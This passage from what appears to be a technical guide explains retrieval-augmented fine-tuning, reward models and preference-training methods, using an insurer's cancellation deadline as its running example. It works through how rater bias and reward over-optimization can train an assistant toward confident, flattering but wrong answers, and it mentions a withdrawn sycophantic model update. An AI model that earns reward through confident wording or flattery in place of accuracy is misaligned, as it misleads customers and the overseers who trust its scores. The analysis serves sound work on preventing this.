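Fine-tuning can still improve how a model uses the passages it receives. *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) included documents in the training examples. Each query came with the document that answered it and several distractors that did not. The sample response quoted the relevant sentence, reasoned from it and then gave the answer. For the insurer, good distractors would be the cancellation clauses of its other products.

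The researchers trained Llama 2 7B this way and compared it with a copy trained on the same kind of questions without documents. They tested both models on yes-or-no medical questions (PubMed), questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia (HotpotQA), and writing programming calls based on documentation.

| Model | PubMed | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
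| Untuned, with retrieval | 58.8 | 0.03 | 26.4 | 8.6 | 43.1 |
| Trained without documents, no retrieval | 59.7 | 6.4 | 61.1 | 84.9 | 86.6 |
| Trained without documents, with retrieval | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 60.3 |
| RAFT, with retrieval | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |

Adding retrieval to the copy trained without documents lowered its score on four of the five tests, much as it did at the heating company. A company that fine-tunes first and adds retrieval later may therefore lose accuracy.

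The comparison with the untuned model exaggerates RAFT's benefit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the untuned model did badly partly because its answering style didn't match the reference answers. The model in the third row is a fairer baseline because it had learned that style. RAFT beat it by about 30 points on two tests but by only about 2 on two others, so the training probably improved reading as well as style. But the scores measure how well the final answers match the references, not whether the quotations support those answers.

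*Dancing in Chains* (2024) measured how well a supplied text supported a model's answers. After training on tasks that depend on such a text, Vicuna 7B kept more closely to the text, but its instruction-following score dropped by 38 percent. Shorter answers explained only part of the drop.

Later studies leave the size of the benefit uncertain. *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) compared strategies at Capital One for tuning the embedding model and the answering model, including independent, joint and two-phase training. All the strategies improved answers about equally, though they required very different amounts of computing. The scores measured overlap with reference wording, so style may account for part of the improvement. *FedRAG* (2025) reports a rise from 22 to 30.5 percent after training,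 but the untrained system's score differed by 10 points between the two runs.

Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model rely less on the text it is given. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) attributes this to common training sets, in which few examples depend on a supplied text. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that training on answers the model already knows also strengthens its reliance on memory. This complicates the advice from Gekhman's and Becker's experiments, which favored training on known facts to avoid guessing. It also gives the insurer another reason to put the terms in its training examples and vary the number of days.

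In some RAFT training examples, Zhang and colleagues removed the document that held the answer but kept the answer, to make the model memorize it. The insurer should not copy this, because it would train the assistant to state deadlines without support. When the document is missing, a refusal is the better sample answer, since retrieval alone doesn't reliably make a model decline. In *Agri-Query* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 7B each answered about a fifth of the questions whose answers were not in the farm machinery manual.

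### When memory and documents disagree

The starting model has probably seen "14 days" in many insurers' terms, so it may answer 14 even when the retrieved clause gives 21. In *ClashEval* (2024), models of that time kept their own wrong answer in 4 to 7 percent of cases where only the document was right.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested newer models on 450 questions about films, books and similar subjects, each paired with a sentence that contradicted the true answer. The table gives the share of questions on which the model adopted the false claim.

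| Model | Sentence supplied with the question | Sentence supplied after the model had answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% |

DeepSeek V3 changed its answer only 53 percent of the time after it had given one. Models also changed their answers less often when the facts were well known. Claude did so for 95 percent of the obscure subjects but only 72 percent of the famous ones. The insurer should therefore retrieve the terms before the assistant's first reply, not after a customer objects.

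When told to use only the document, the models adopted its answer essentially 100 percent of the time on a subset of the questions. Real company terms may be harder, since these documents were single sentences that stated the answer outright. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that, under a similar instruction, models were still less accurate when the document conflicted with their memory. Facts that change seem to be the hardest. In work summarized in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), supplied text was less likely to change a model's answer about facts that change regularly than about facts that never do. *MMKU-Bench* (2026) tested models that also take images and found them worse at using documents about updated facts than about unfamiliar ones.

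Models that follow nearly any document also follow outdated ones, and outdated documents are now the bigger danger. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had reversed. Each model was given one genuine but superseded document for each question it had answered correctly on its own. Without any instruction to trust the document, Llama got 30 percent of these questions wrong and Qwen 37 percent. Telling them to follow it raised the rates to 66 and 75 percent. GPT-5.5 changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. With current documents, the open models followed the text 97 to 100 percent of the time. Telling a model to follow the document therefore protects the insurer from errors in the model's memory, but increases the risk from outdated documents.

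The company has to keep the old terms because customers who bought before 1 April still have 21 days. Ahmed and colleagues found that dates alone changed the models' answers very little. When they added a statement of when the old rule stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in at least 47, though smaller models improved less. Ranking newer documents higher reduced the errors by only 5 to 10 points. So every passage from the old terms should include a line such as "Applies only to policies sold before 1 April 2027", and the assistant needs the customer's purchase date.

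### Whether stronger models make training unnecessary

Fine-tuning may be unnecessary, because a strong model already reads documents well and a prompt can specify how it should answer, cite and decline. OpenAI is withdrawing fine-tuning and recommends newer models instead. Some models also accept inputs long enough to hold a company's complete terms, which would remove the search step.

The last part of that argument is the weakest. In *Agri-Query*, answers were significantly worse when the whole 59,000-token manual was supplied than when passages were retrieved from it. Newer models may have closed that gap, but they still have to process the whole text. At the GPT-4o price Sturm and colleagues used, 59,000 tokens cost 16 cents per question before any discount for repeated text, compared with 0.3 cents for ten passages from BMW's manuals.

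BMW would need some 40 million answers a year to break even on cost, the first argument that defenders of training make. With retrieval, its fine-tuned GPT-4o used 21 tokens per answer on the manuals instead of 55, which saves time, because a model writes one token after another, and about 0.04 cents per answer. Hosting the tuned model cost $1.70 an hour, or about $15,000 a year. BMW's prompts also set no limit on length, and asking for brief answers is free.

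Privacy is a better reason to run a model on the company's own machines than to train one. Shi and colleagues built their training data and trained their model locally, so the heating company's documents never left its control. But an open model with no company-specific training can search local documents just as privately. At BMW, the open model Llama 3.3 70B performed competitively with GPT-4o when both used retrieval.

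The case for training is most convincing for specialized procedures. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) trained small Granite models with LoRA to decide when a question is ambiguous and which options to offer the user. Given retrieved documents, they did better than much larger prompted models, including GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b, which often left out equally valid options. A trained model kept its lead on banking and telecommunications questions, which the training had not covered. The insurer's assistant needs this skill because it must ask which policy the customer has and when they bought it before it can give a cancellation period. But the best models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b, so the insurer should first test whether one of them asks the right questions with a good prompt.

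## Turning human judgements into a reward

The model first learns from sample answers. It is then trained on people's judgements of its own answers, which can teach it accuracy only if those judgements depended on accuracy. For example, a customer who reads "You have 30 days" may give the answer a thumbs up and learn only on day 25 that the insurer allows 21.

### What each kind of judgement measures

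The insurer can collect at least five kinds of judgement.

| Judgement | Who judges | What they can see | Could they detect the false "30 days"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | Hired rater | The query and both answers | Only with the current terms and time to check them |
| Grade against a written rubric | Expert | The query, the answer, the terms and the required points | Yes, if the rubric covers the deadline |
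| Thumbs up or down | Customer | The answer and their own situation | Rarely at the time |
| Draft accepted or corrected | Support staff | The draft, the customer's file and the terms | Yes, if they check before sending |
| Case resolved or not | Nobody directly; software records whether the customer came back | Later contacts | Only if the customer returns before the case closes |

Raters who compare two answers often use a scale of five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers then usually reduce these ratings to which answer won. Rejecting an answer because its deadline is wrong then counts the same as slightly preferring the other answer's greeting. The winning answer may also be wrong. If one answer gives a deadline of 30 days and the other 14, the rater's choice doesn't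 establish that either is correct. Hiring raters is also expensive. Lambert's example of a small contract with a data supplier costs about $500,000.

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined rubrics with automatic scoring. Legal annotators used a reference answer to list what each response had to contain. Fixed rules scored the answers that a program could check, such as predicted criminal sentences, and a language model scored the rest against the rubric. The researchers paired answers whose scores clearly differed, had a person check each pair, and kept the 1,331 pairs on which the person agreed with the automatic score. The insurer's rubric would require 21 days, the starting date and the exception for short travel policies. It might still miss an error nobody thought to list, such as an invented cancellation fee.

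Customers' reactions cost nothing, but few customers react. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on heart reactions to messages from Meta's chatbot. About 0.1 percent of its messages receive a heart, and they labeled messages without one as negative. Under that rule, an answer that gave a customer the right deadline would be labeled negative if the customer read it and left without clicking.

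Of the five kinds of feedback, staff corrections are probably the best for improving factual accuracy. When a support agent changes "30 days" to "21 days" and sends the message, the insurer gets a preference pair whose two answers differ only in the number. Airbnb, for example, collects feedback from its support agents as they work. An accepted draft is weaker evidence, because a busy agent may have sent it without reading it.

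Resolution is recorded for a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which answer helped. If the software closes cases after a week without messages, it will also count the case of the customer who was given the wrong deadline as a success.

### From choices to scores

A reward model turns these choices into a score for any answer, including answers that nobody has judged. Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a positive strength *s*, and the probability that answer A beats answer B is A's share of the total:

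$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A+s_B}$$

Developers write each strength as *e* to the power of a score *r*, which can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom by A's strength leaves the logistic function *σ* of the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

To compute the scores, Lambert explains, developers usually add a small layer to a language model. The layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. Training then makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average negative logarithm of their probabilities:

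$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the rater prefers A is 1/(1 + *e*^−0.8) = 0.69. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the rater chose B, the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17, and training narrows the gap. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap equals the predicted probability of the answer the rater did not choose, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

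The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes none of them, so the insurer can't pick a score above which an answer counts as true. Training also never compares an answer to one query with an answer to another, so a correct answer about cancellation may score lower than a wrong one about refunds.

The formula also assumes that one number can represent what people want. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that this would follow from a 1947 theorem if preferences met certain conditions, such as never preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. It argues that human preferences meet essentially none of these conditions. They change over time, depend on how someone frames the question, and combine several qualities. A reward model for the insurer has to combine accuracy, tone and length in one number.

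### How confident wording earns a higher score

Suppose the insurer's raters don't have the terms. They compare "You have 30 days" with "I believe it's 21 days, but please check your documents", and 75 percent choose the first because it sounds surer. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals that share, which requires a score gap of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in favor of the wrong answer. If the two answers swapped numbers, the raters would choose the same way, and the firm answer would again score 1.10 higher. The fitted score is therefore, up to a constant:

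$$r = 0 \times \text{correct} + 1.10 \times \text{confident}$$

The reward model learned to measure confidence, although it wasn't designed to, because training fitted it to whatever in the text predicted the choices. Here the wording predicted them, and the number of days did not. Collecting more judgements of this kind would only make the estimate of 1.10 more precise.

Giving the terms to a few raters doesn't fix the problem. If 20 percent of raters check the terms and always choose the correct answer, while the others choose as before, the wrong answer still wins 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 percent of the comparisons. More than a third of raters have to check before the correct answer wins most comparisons. Even then, the reward model needs some way to determine whether 21 or 30 is correct when it scores new answers. It can memorize the number from the training pairs, but it will then be out of date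 when the terms change. Alternatively, the insurer can include the relevant clause in the model's input.

Researchers have found other hidden factors in real reward models. Han and colleagues trained one on the hearts users sent to a chatbot's answers, and it mainly captured positive tone. It sometimes penalized valid refusals, since people rarely send a heart when they are turned down, and filtering the training data hardly helped. Yet across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users sent hearts. A reward model can thus predict people's reactions accurately without measuring whether the answers are true. OpenAI also had a problem with tone, and withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025.

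In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) wanted reward models that prefer answers supported by the supplied documents, and prefer a refusal when the documents don't contain the answer. Length was the hidden factor in their results. Without training for this task, 14 open models did only slightly better than chance on a general test. The researchers then built preference pairs from 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, and a language model labeled the answers. One model, Ministral 8B, chose the preferred answer in 59.3 percent of the test pairs before training and 61.9 percent after training on the original pairs.

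In those pairs, refusals tended to be shorter than the unsupported answers they were preferred over, while complete answers could be longer than incomplete ones. After the researchers rewrote refusals and bad answers to similar lengths, training raised accuracy to 81.8 percent, and to 84.9 percent with general pairs added. The rewritten refusals may have been easy to recognize, so a test on American housing law is more convincing. On that test, training raised the model's accuracy from 54.2 to 70.4 percent. Before training, the model had preferred "Yes" as the answer to nearly every question. Rewards from such a model would train the insurer's assistant to tell all customers that they can still cancel.

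### When raters disagree, and when they agree on a mistake

Even careful raters disagree. When Huang and colleagues had people independently judge a sample of their legal pairs, the raters agreed 79 percent of the time. Clearer instructions can reduce disagreement. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a study of answers about images and text, better instructions raised unanimous agreement among the three annotators on correctness from 61 to 75 percent.

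Random mistakes by raters do limited harm in training. If raters choose the correct answer 80 percent of the time and err at random, the best-fitting score gap is ln 4 = 1.39, which still favors the correct answer. The mistakes do more harm in testing, where they can shrink a real 15-point difference in accuracy between two reward models to 9 points. A model that is right 95 percent of the time appears to be right 77 percent of the time when tested against these labels, and one that is right 80 percent of the time appears to be right 68 percent of the time.

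*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on developing a social chatbot, reports a similar effect. Three annotators judged each pair, and the developers trained a reward model on one randomly chosen judgement per pair. Training raised the model's accuracy only from 59.0 to 60.2 percent when measured against single judgements, but from 66.8 to 71.0 percent on pairs where all three annotators agreed. The insurer could likewise train on single judgements and keep unanimously judged pairs for testing. However, these annotators judged how engaging the answers were, and the developers warn that factual work may need stricter agreement in training too.

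Averaging ratings doesn't remove mistakes that the raters share. Three raters who don't know the terms can all agree on the firm answer that gives 30 days. The insurer therefore needs judgements from the few employees who know the terms. Even researchers most often have just one expert, according to *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). The paper suggests having that expert judge a sample, then checking whether a language model or a non-expert person matches the expert more closely. Whichever matches more closely can judge the rest.

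The insurer can also be selective about what its experts judge. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters trained its own models for legal, tax and news work. The company focused its expert data collection on topics that its existing training data covered thinly. For the insurer, that would mean sending the travel exception to an expert before another routine question about opening hours.

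### Who leaves feedback

Another problem with thumbs ratings is that the customers who click are not typical. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed assistant that scored 34 percent on raw ratings but had an estimated true quality of 83 percent. A plausible difference in click rates is enough to produce that gap. Suppose 8,300 of 10,000 customers are satisfied and 1 percent of them click, while 9.5 percent of the other 1,700 do. The insurer receives 83 thumbs up and about 162 thumbs down, which is 34 percent positive.

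To correct for this, Morandi and Viswanathan sort conversations by topic, estimate satisfaction within each topic, and weight the topics by how often they come up rather than by how often people rate them. They tested the method on simulated feedback, using GPT-4's scores as the ground truth. Raw ratings were off by 25 to 43 percentage points. The correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points when it also used rough figures for how often users give a thumbs up and how far thumbs down outnumber thumbs up. Without those figures, the error was 22 to 33 points.

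Even a perfect correction would only recover the share of satisfied customers. A customer correctly told that their 21 days ran out yesterday may well click thumbs down, while one wrongly told they have 30 days is happy for now.

### How well reward models judge facts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 475 questions about factual accuracy. Each question comes with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. The reward model has to score the accurate one highest, which guessing would achieve 25 percent of the time. Some of the wrong answers came from models told to make subtle errors. Two language models labeled the answers, and the researchers used only labels on which both agreed.

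The strongest models in the published results scored between 67 and 87 percent on these questions. Six of them also appear in the results of Huang and colleagues, whose legal test offers only two answers per question. Two of the six are Gemini models, which are general language models that the researchers prompted to act as judges, and the other four are trained reward models.

| Model | RewardBench 2, factuality (chance 25%) | Legal pairs, all (chance 50%) | Legal pairs, knowledge only |
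|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6% | 70.9% | 68.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 79.9% | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 76.2% | 71.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% | 81.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 74.3% | 68.9% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 78.5% | 81.5% |

The model that scores highest of the six on general facts scores lower on legal pairs, even though choosing between two answers should be easier than choosing among four. Gemini 2.5 Flash comes last on general facts but second on law. A high score on a public benchmark is therefore a poor reason to trust a reward model to judge answers about insurance terms. Newer general models do better on the legal pairs: GPT-5.5 scores 83.7 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 86.9 percent.

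Supplying the verified answer helped as much as choosing a much stronger model. With that answer in its input, the small Qwen3-14B's score rose from 77.8 to 86.1 percent on the legal pairs, and from 76.6 to 90.7 percent on those about legal knowledge. Claude Opus 4.7's overall score rose from 86.9 to 91.8 percent. The insurer holds verified answers to the questions in its training set, so it can include them in its reward model's input too.

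Reward models also become less accurate on newer judgements. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a model trained on judgements up to 23 September 2024 was right on 72.5 percent of the pairs in that batch but only 57.2 percent in the October batch. The insurer should keep testing its reward model on recent judgements, particularly after the terms change.

Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's overall benchmark score correlated strongly (0.87) with how well it picked the best of 16 finished answers. The score was much less predictive of the results of reinforcement learning, where reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results. They conclude that an accurate reward model is necessary for RLHF but not sufficient.

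### People, model judges and programs

Suppliers and developers often say "RLHF" when no person judged the answers. The reward can come from people's choices, from a language model that replaces those people, or from a program that checks the answer. A buyer should ask which source a supplier means, because the three sources detect different errors.

People's judgements are the only direct evidence of what customers or staff prefer, but people catch a false deadline only when they check it. A model judge can grade thousands of answers overnight, but like a person, it needs the current terms. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) found that the models of that time fell short of human experts on specialist judgements in three fields. A program that checks the number of days in an answer against the verified figure of 21 isn't affected by confident wording. However,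 it can check only what someone specified in advance, and it can't tell whether an explanation is clear.

One reward can combine several of these. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1* describes an example from the 2025 launch of OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning. A model answers questions about a company's security policies with "yes", "no" or "needs review" and explains its answer. The grader scores both the verdict and the explanation. A program can check the verdict against a stored answer, but scoring the explanation generally takes a model or a person.

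Google, Microsoft and Amazon all offer cloud services that train a model on people's choices, Google through preference tuning and the other two through DPO. For reinforcement learning, Google accepts a reward from a model judge or a program, while Microsoft and Amazon use a grader that the customer supplies. None of the three fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to the choices of a company's own reviewers, so the insurer would have to train one itself.

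## Training the model against the reward

Once the insurer can score answers, it can train the assistant to write answers that score higher, whether or not they are accurate.

### Reward minus drift

The policy, meaning the assistant during this training, has to earn a high reward without changing too much. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, give the standard objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

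The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, which measures how much the policy differs from the reference model, a frozen copy of the assistant from before this stage. The penalty is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and *β* sets how heavily it is weighted. The objective is the same whether the reward comes from a model of people's choices or from a program.

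The penalty is there because the reward model learned from answers like those the assistant already wrote. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that training changes the answers, which changes where the reward model has to extrapolate.

### One step of PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in the original recipe, repeats four operations:

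1. The policy writes answers to a batch of queries.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the software subtracts the KL penalty.
3. A value model predicts the reward the policy can expect at each point in an answer. The difference between the actual and the expected result is the advantage.
4. The optimizer raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones, within a limit called the clip.

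Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the training software handles four models at once: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and the value model.

Suppose the insurer's assistant gives one of two answers about cancellation. A blunt, correct answer has a probability of 0.6 and a reward of 1.0, and a confident, wrong one has a probability of 0.4 and a reward of 1.5. If the value model has learned the average reward of 1.2, the correct answer has an advantage of −0.2 and the wrong one has an advantage of +0.3. PPO then makes the correct answer less likely because its reward, though positive, is below average.

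For each token, PPO maximizes:

$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\bigr),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token})}$$

*A* is the advantage, and *ρ* is the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated the answer. A common value for *ε* is 0.2. If the token "30" had a probability of 0.40 and the updates raise it to 0.48, the ratio reaches 1.2 and this answer stops raising the probability. The clip slows drift but doesn't prevent it, because the next batch starts from 0.48. After three batches, the probability could reach 0.69.

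### How GRPO replaces the value model

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the same clipped update but has no value model. The policy writes several answers to the same query, and the software compares each one with the group's average. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives the advantage of answer *g* as:

$$A_g=\frac{r_g-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If the assistant writes eight answers, five correct and three wrong, the average reward is 1.19 and the standard deviation is 0.24. Each wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.29, and each correct one gets −0.77.

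Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference between scores. If the wrong answers had scored 1.01 instead of 1.5, the advantages would be the same. A reward model that scores a confident tone slightly higher can therefore have as much effect on a group as one that scores it much higher. Some variants leave out the division for this kind of reason.

When every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. With groups of eight answers and a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, this happens in less than 2 percent of groups if the assistant is right 60 percent of the time, and in 66 percent of groups if it is right 95 percent of the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises logging the share of these groups from the first step, since learning can stop while the other curves look fine.

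A reward model hides the problem because its scores almost never tie. If all eight answers say 30 days, their scores still differ slightly, and only because of wording. GRPO then enlarges these differences and trains the assistant on style.

The choice between PPO and GRPO depends mostly on computing resources. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared them in more than 1,200 training runs on control tasks, mathematics and agents that work in a computer terminal. PPO generally performed better when each update used few answers, but GRPO caught up as the number grew. For the terminal agents, PPO did better with 128 attempts per update, and the two were level at 2,048. A company that can run only small batches might therefore do better with PPO, even though it needs an extra model.

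### Where the objective leads

The objective has an exact solution. Each answer's new probability is its old probability times *e* to the power of its reward divided by *β*, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

With *β* at 0.5, the insurer's two answers come out like this:

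| | Correct, blunt | Wrong, confident |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Reward | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| *e* to the power of reward/*β* | 7.39 | 20.09 |
| Old probability × that factor | 4.43 | 8.03 |
| New probability | 35.6% | 64.4% |

The assistant used to be right more than half the time, and now it is wrong 64 percent of the time. But its average reward has risen from 1.20 to 1.32 and the KL divergence is a modest 0.12, so the training logs show no obvious problem.

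A larger *β* limits the damage. When *β* is 2, the wrong answer ends at 46 percent, compared with 99 percent when *β* is 0.1. But no value of *β* brings it below the 40 percent it started with, because the penalty only keeps the assistant close to its old behavior, regardless of which answer is true.

Current practice often uses a very small penalty or none. Wang, Wong and Belkin set *β* to 0.001. At that value, if training reached the optimum, a reward difference of 0.01 between two answers would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by about 22,000. Such a model stays close to its starting point mainly because training ends long before the optimum.

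A reward model's mistake on a rare answer can have a large effect after training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a case in which a model gives each of two ordinary answers 49 percent of the time and a bad answer 2 percent of the time, but the bad answer has the highest reward. The reward model ranks the ordinary answers correctly, so it would probably pass a test on typical output. If the bad answer's reward were 1 point above the others and *β* were 0.2, training would raise its probability from 2 to 75 percent.

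This stage is a poor way to teach the assistant a number it doesn't know, because a rare correct answer may not become much more likely. If the assistant says "21 days" once in a thousand answers, and that answer earns 1 point more than every other, its probability at a *β* of 0.5 rises only to 0.7 percent. In practice the gain may be smaller, since fewer than 1 percent of groups of eight answers would contain the correct one.

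### DPO: skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same optimum from preference pairs alone. Its derivation starts by solving the formula above for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

*Z* is impossible to compute in practice, because it sums over every answer the model could write. But the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, and both answers to a query share the same *Z*, so it cancels. Putting the policy in place of the optimum gives a loss with no reward model in it:

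$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Here *y_c* is the answer the rater chose, and *y_r* is the one the rater rejected. In the insurer's example, the wrong answer rose from 0.4 to 0.644 and the correct one fell from 0.6 to 0.356. With these numbers, the formula gives 0.24 − (−0.26) = 0.5, which is the original difference in reward.

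DPO therefore learns the raters' mistakes just as faithfully. Raters who didn't have the terms gave the firmly worded wrong answer a 1.10-point lead, which at a *β* of 0.5 would raise that answer's probability from 40 to 86 percent.

DPO's loss depends on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose staff have corrected a draft from "30 days" to "21 days", and the assistant answers 30 days 50 percent of the time and 21 days 10 percent of the time. If training cuts both to 5 percent, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.37, although the correct answer is now half as likely. The other 90 percent goes to answers that nobody compared, such as 14 days. The insurer should log the probability of the chosen answers as well as the loss.

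PPO and GRPO keep sampling new answers, whereas standard DPO trains on a fixed dataset. *The Value of RL in Fine-Tuning*, a summary of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, reports that reinforcement learning had a consistent advantage in experiments. In theory, sampling new answers shouldn't help, and the original paper observes that passing the data through a reward model can only lose information. The proposed explanation for the advantage is that a good answer can be simpler to recognize than to write. That seems right for a reward model that has the insurance terms in its input, because it only has to check a number.

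### KTO and ORPO: other kinds of company data

Most companies have few preference pairs and a great many single verdicts, such as thumbs ratings. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on these. It takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains against losses. For each answer it measures how much more likely the answer has become than under the reference model, and compares that with a baseline *z*, an estimate of the policy's overall drift:

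$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_{\text{good}}\bigl[1-\sigma(\beta(u-z))\bigr] & \text{for a good answer}\\[1mm] \lambda_{\text{bad}}\bigl[1-\sigma(\beta(z-u))\bigr] & \text{for a bad answer}\end{cases}\qquad u=\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The two weights *λ* compensate for unequal numbers of thumbs up and thumbs down. With 83 thumbs up and 162 thumbs down, the insurer would weight each thumbs up about twice as heavily as each thumbs down. The weights don't correct for which customers click, or for a thumbs up given to a wrong answer. Ratings from staff who checked each answer against the terms would be much better labels, and KTO can use them without anyone writing a second answer.

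Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. It adds a second term to the usual loss on the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_c)-\lambda\ln\sigma\left(\ln\frac{\text{odds}(y_c)}{\text{odds}(y_r)}\right),\qquad \text{odds}(y)=\frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

*P* is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. If *P* is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.8 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 4, and the second term is 1.61 before weighting by *λ*. That term falls to 0.69 when the odds are equal. The first term pushes up the chosen answer's own probability, which DPO can allow to fall.

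ORPO suits support drafts that staff have corrected, because the corrected text serves as both a sample answer and the preferred answer in a pair with the original draft. ORPO saves memory by not using a reference model, but nothing in its loss explicitly keeps the assistant close to its starting behavior. This matters more for a company that starts with a finished assistant than for one that starts with a base model.

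| Method | Learns from | Models besides the policy | Company data it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | A score for each new answer | Reward, reference, value | Enough judgements to fit a reliable reward model |
| GRPO | Scores for a group of new answers | Reward model or program, usually a reference | Answers that a program or a well-tested reward model can score |
| DPO | Preference pairs | Reference | Expert comparisons, corrected drafts |
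| KTO | Single good or bad labels | Reference | Staff audits, accepted and rejected drafts, thumbs ratings |
| ORPO | Preference pairs | None | Corrected drafts, when there has been no fine-tuning yet |

Microsoft and Amazon don't list KTO or ORPO, so the insurer would probably have to run those two itself on an open-weight model.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Over-optimization means training so hard against an imperfect reward that the reward keeps rising while real quality falls. The classic experiment is from 2023, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI. They let one large reward model play the part of the human raters, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and trained policies against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept climbing. The large model's score rose, peaked and then fell, roughly along this curve:

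$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

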